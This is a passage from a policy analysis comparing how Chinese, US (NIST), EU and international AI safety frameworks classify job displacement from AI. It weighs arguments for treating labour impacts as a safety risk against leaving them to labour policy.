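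Wang and Wu point out that Chinese pensions depend on contributions from wages, so they could run short if AI makes profits grow faster than wages. They suggest that the government explore an "agent social-security levy" on companies that replace workers with AI on a large scale. The levy would fund unemployment benefits, training and pensions.

Wang and Wu sensibly advise against simply charging for each agent, since one agent may process 10,000 claims a day while another books a single manager's flights. They would instead consider profits, value added and changes in the wage bill. This would catch an insurer that dismissed its clerks, but it might miss a new insurer that had never hired any, even if the new company took the older one's customers. The levy would also make replacing workers more expensive when the State Council wants faster AI adoption, and Wang and Wu accept that the idea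 needs more study.

Wang and Wu's argument for sharing the gains doesn't depend on the levy. In August 2026, output in China's high-tech manufacturing was 16.7% higher than a year earlier, while retail sales were up only 0.4%. The gap has many possible causes and doesn't show that AI is displacing workers. But Wang and Wu fear that if most people's incomes don't keep up with what the economy can produce, weak consumption will eventually hold back growth, including in the industries that AI has made more productive.

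## How Western and international frameworks place job displacement

The closest American counterpart to the Chinese framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Sheehan and Singer compare the two because neither is binding and both can shape later standards. Neither NIST's list of generative AI risks nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names job displacement. The *International AI Safety Report*, which has a Chinese nominee on its advisory panel, has a section on job displacement.

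### NIST's framework and profile

NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is a general procedure with four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST adapts it to particular technologies in companion documents called profiles. The profile for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks, including help with making weapons, false output, loss of privacy, environmental damage and copyright infringement, but not job loss.

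NIST mentions labour markets only in a passage on the scope of risks. It writes that a risk may exist in a single model, in a particular use, or at the "ecosystem level", beyond any one system or organisation. Its examples of ecosystem-level risks include effects on labour markets and the creative economies. The 200 companies that each cut 25 customer-service jobs fit this level because the loss is visible only in the total.

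In May 2024, six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, wrote to NIST in a personal capacity to propose adding six risks to its draft profile, starting with "labor automation risks". In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) argued briefly that generative AI can automate tasks and sometimes cause job loss, which tends to go along with physical, mental and social harm.

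NIST kept its twelve headings and didn't add one for any of the six proposals, which covered labour, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. NIST therefore didn't single out labour for rejection.

NIST doesn't explain the decision, but it says it left out risks without an existing evidence base. In a footnote, it adds that few studies had yet looked at generative AI's effect on the labour market. The public working group that advised NIST focused only on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. Testing would do little to protect workers, since a model that passes every test can still displace them.

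As a harm, job displacement would fit NIST's approach. In another footnote, on bias, NIST says it highlights cases in which people end up worse off than they would have been without any AI system. A translator who loses a job to software is worse off in this way.

NIST was still revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in August 2026. According to the notice on the framework's web page, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction is to remove material and doesn't concern employment, so it gives no reason to expect a new entry on jobs.

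### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding and classes AI systems for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as high-risk. This brings duties such as human oversight, which are meant to stop the systems from treating people unfairly. The rules apply to an AI system that a publisher uses to choose which translators to dismiss, but not to translation software that leads it to dismiss half of them by doing half the work, because that software makes no decisions about staff.

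The Act also has rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Their developers can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which helps them show that they comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*). Under the code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), signatories always assess four "systemic" risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

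Developers must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes privacy, the environment, democratic processes and "economic security". The final appendix on systemic risks doesn't mention employment. The nearest item is "economic security", which the code doesn't define. EU officials more often use the phrase for dangers such as dependence on foreign suppliers or leaks of sensitive technology, but job loss would be relevant if the phrase also meant a reliable household income.

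Even on the household reading, job displacement would have to meet the Act's definition of a systemic risk. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely, and large-scale displacement could plausibly do both. It must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is harder to show. If an older model can answer an airline's routine customer questions, the resulting loss of call-centre jobs isn't specific to the most advanced models. Job losses that only the newest agents could cause might qualify. A developer could therefore classify some job losses from AI as a systemic risk but not others.

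The code does mention the automation of one kind of work. It lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, presumably because AI could then improve too fast for people to control, rather than because AI researchers could lose their jobs.

The code requires developers to analyse each systemic risk, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and report to the EU's AI Office. They also commit to basing the decision to release a model on the result.

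METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample policy for developers who want to follow the code. Under the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the developer always assesses the four named risks and selects others by criteria such as the scale of the impact. The August 2025 version mentions economic security as an example, but the matching passage in the November version has no examples. METR doesn't offer the policy as a recommendation, and the change doesn't necessarily mean that it considers economic harm unimportant, but a company that started from the November text could easily overlook jobs.

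### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to lead the work on the EU code, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The report gives employment much more attention than the code does, probably because it summarises research for governments, whereas companies use the code to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya and the United Nations, nominated members of the report's advisory panel. The published list doesn't include the United States, although many researchers at American institutions helped write the report. The panel gave only technical feedback, so China's nomination of a member doesn't mean its government endorses the findings. Two of the people who had asked NIST to add labour automation, Malcolm Murray and Sam Manning, also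 worked on the report.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers two systemic risks, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, but it kept labour market impacts.

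By one estimate, general-purpose AI could affect tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. In most experiments in real workplaces, AI raised productivity on particular tasks by 15–30%. The evidence on its effect on employment is more mixed.

| Where researchers looked | What they found |
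|---|---|
| Denmark and the United States, whole economy | No discernible link between AI and overall employment |
| One online freelance platform, four months after ChatGPT's release | Writing jobs down 2%; writers' monthly earnings down 5.2% |
| Demand for freelance skills after ChatGPT's release | Sharp fall for writing and translation; 24% rise for machine-learning programming |
| US occupations highly exposed to AI | Employment down for younger workers, steady or up for older ones |
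| UK firms highly exposed to AI | Slower hiring, especially for junior positions |

These findings are compatible. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of a country's workers and a tenth of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by only 0.2%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

TC260's 2025 warning of a "significant" decline in demand for traditional labour goes beyond the evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed. But the employment studies in their review come mostly from a few Western countries, so they can't rule out a decline in China. The review also includes only research published before December 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since then.

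They report that the effect of automation depends on which part of a job it removes, a finding that would have made TC260's warning more precise. For example, a bookkeeper may both enter receipts and advise on tax. If software takes over the receipts, the remaining work requires more skill, so wages tend to rise while the number of jobs falls. If it takes over the tax advice, more people can do the remaining work, so there are more jobs at lower pay, a harm that a count of jobs would not show.

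Economists disagree about how AI will affect wages and employment, partly because they make different assumptions about whether it will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. If it does, some expect both to be much lower. Others expect new kinds of work to make up for the losses, as happened after earlier waves of automation, though displaced workers often suffered in the meantime.

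Bengio and colleagues describe two technical measures that researchers have proposed. One is to slow deployment so that workers have time to adapt. The other, which resembles Cai Fang's proposal for China, is to favour AI that complements workers over AI that replaces them. They caution that it is often hard to predict whether a system will complement or replace workers, and that studies of retraining have had mixed results. They make no policy recommendations, so the inclusion of labour on their list does not require any government or company to act.

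### What "systemic" means

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. They note that the EU uses the word differently. Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic because of the model's power and the scale of the possible harm. One terrorist group using an advanced model to make a biological weapon would be a systemic risk in the EU, but Bengio and colleagues would class it as malicious use. Conversely, they count thousands of ordinary companies automating their offices as a source of systemic risk, while the EU might not.

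NIST mentions a third use of the term, suggesting that organisations could group data privacy, environmental damage and intellectual property as "ecosystem / societal risks (or systemic risks)". This grouping is optional, and NIST took it partly from an earlier version of the international report.

TC260's term "derivative" is closest to "systemic" in the international report, since both cover the effects of mass adoption, but the two don't match, as the table shows.

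| Risk | TC260, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues | EU code | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | Derivative | Systemic | Not named | Not listed; labour markets are an example of ecosystem-level effects |
| Emotional dependence on AI | Derivative | Systemic, under human autonomy | Not named; "public mental health" is an example | Listed, under human–AI configuration |
| Loss of human control | Derivative | Malfunction | One of the four named systemic risks | Not listed |
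| Environmental damage | Derivative | Outside the 2026 scope | An example to consider | Listed |

The EU does not explicitly require developers to assess job displacement. However, someone who knows that the EU regulates systemic risks from AI could easily conclude that it does after reading in the international report that labour market impacts are systemic.

### The case for counting job loss as a safety risk

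*Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks*, a commentary that Brookings published in August 2023, is an early argument for including jobs in frameworks for assessing AI's impact. It criticises standard setters and international organisations for leaving labour demand out of theirs. Both writers had contributed to guidelines on AI and shared prosperity from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

One argument for treating job displacement as a safety risk is the severity of the harm. Work gives people an income and often a community and a purpose, and researchers have linked job loss to addiction, mental illness and regional decline. The same is true of jobs lost in a recession or when a factory moves abroad, but few people would call those safety risks.

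Their argument about incentives is more specific to automation. They say the US tax code favours spending on software over wages, and that barriers to labour mobility make workers artificially scarce. This gives employers a reason to buy "so-so technology", which removes jobs without raising productivity much. At a self-service checkout, for instance, the customer does the scanning that a cashier used to do. Unions might once have pushed back, but only 6% of US private-sector workers belong to one. They conclude that AI developers' choices therefore matter all the more.

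This is a good reply to anyone who would leave the matter to the market. It is a weaker argument for putting jobs in a safety framework, because a legislature could change the tax code directly. But legislatures are slow, and the writers want companies and governments to start examining the effects now. They recommend using a "Job Impact Assessment" to look for signs that a system will help or harm workers. A regional government could also use it to judge a company's promise of jobs before granting a tax break.

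They add that benefits to some people don't cancel out harm to others. A supermarket's customers might each save a few cents a week while the cashier loses a whole wage. They accept that predictions about labour demand are uncertain, but don't think this excuses failing to ask who will lose.

### The case for leaving it to labour policy

The main argument on the other side is that governments are better placed than developers to act on job displacement. A developer who discovers that a model could help someone make a weapon can filter the training data or make the model refuse. But it can't know whether an insurer will use a claims system to dismiss half its clerks or to handle twice as many claims. Withholding the system would prevent both the dismissals and the gain in productivity, since, as Bengio and colleagues note, the risks to workers and the productivity gains often come from the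 same applications. A government can pay unemployment benefits or fund training without predicting which systems will displace which workers.

Murray and colleagues wanted job loss on NIST's list, but some of their general advice supports leaving it off. They told NIST to decide whether its list covers all the effects of a model or only first-order ones. Job displacement depends on employers' decisions and customer demand as well as on the model, so a list of first-order effects might well leave it out. They also noted that organisations use such lists to make a named person accountable for each risk. An AI company could make an employee responsible for preventing weapons misuse, but an employee responsible for job displacement would have no say over an insurer's staffing.

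Labour ministries do lack information, which is a serious disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues say that data linking AI use to employment are scarce, particularly outside the United States. Developers hold some of the missing data. An October 2025 update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), includes a chart of how often people used Anthropic's Claude for the tasks of different occupations. Use was highest for work such as software development and lowest for physical labour. A ministry couldn't have produced that chart from its own surveys of employers. There is thus a reasonable case for a limited entry on jobs in safety frameworks, under which developers would share such data and labour ministries would decide how to respond.

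### Whether China takes the matter more seriously

TC260's framework explicitly names falling demand for labour as a risk, which NIST and the EU code do not. This is some evidence of concern, but the framework is voluntary and apparently has no measure for displaced workers. By contrast, an EU developer who identified job displacement as a systemic risk under the code would have to assess it and act on the result.

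Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. Listing a risk in a Chinese framework could therefore eventually matter more than listing it in an American one, but only if there is a countermeasure to turn into a standard. They also think China currently gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

The Western omissions are weak evidence of indifference, because other laws cover layoffs whatever the cause. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. EU law requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives first. A company closing a large translation department would have these duties whether it was replacing the staff with AI or a cheaper contractor. China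 also has rules on mass layoffs, so comparing only AI safety documents leaves out much of the protection on both sides.

However, this division of labour between institutions leaves a gap, because the early losses that Bengio and colleagues describe are mostly in freelance work and junior hiring, which laws on mass layoffs don't cover. A publisher doesn't have to notify a freelance translator that it will be sending fewer books, or consult graduates about a trainee post it has decided not to create.
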